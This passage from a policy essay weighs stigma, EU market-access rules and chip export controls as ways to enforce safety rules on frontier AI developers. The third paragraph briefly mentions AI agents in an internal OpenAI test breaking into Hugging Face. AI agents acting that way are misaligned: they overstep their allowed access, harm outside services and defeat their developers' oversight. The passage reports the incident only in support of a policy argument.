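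Nobody has shown that stigma would work on frontier AI. Campaigners against landmines could point to a specific weapon and the people it had maimed. Office workers use frontier models to write letters, and the models' worst effects may not have happened yet. It might be easier to stigmatize a specific practice, such as releasing a model without outside tests, than the technology itself.

Market access is a stronger reply, because the EU already uses a version of it. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Act's code of practice in 2025, although the US government had agreed to no such rules. Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, but its refusal suggests that this pressure has limits.

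A rule about sales also covers only what a company sells. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal OpenAI test, and a company could use a dangerous model for its own research for months without offering it to European customers. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. It is unclear whether the EU would keep its rules if that threat became serious, and smaller markets would find it much harder to keep theirs.

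Supply chains offer the most direct power over AI development. Denying chips seems to slow a producer down, and the evidence is both good and one-sided. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, at American urging. In November 2026 Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best that China could buy under licence, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own.

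Restricting chip exports may push China to manage without foreign chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 as companies tried to build their own supply, and Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will speed up self-sufficiency. A coalition that enforced safety rules by withholding chips would therefore weaken its own leverage over time.

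More importantly, the United States was behind these restrictions. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say over where they go, and Taiwan and South Korea would risk their protector's goodwill if they withheld chips from American companies. Suppliers have never jointly used chips to make the United States accept a safety rule. The method has worked against the second-largest producer with the help of the largest, but this does not show that it would work against both.
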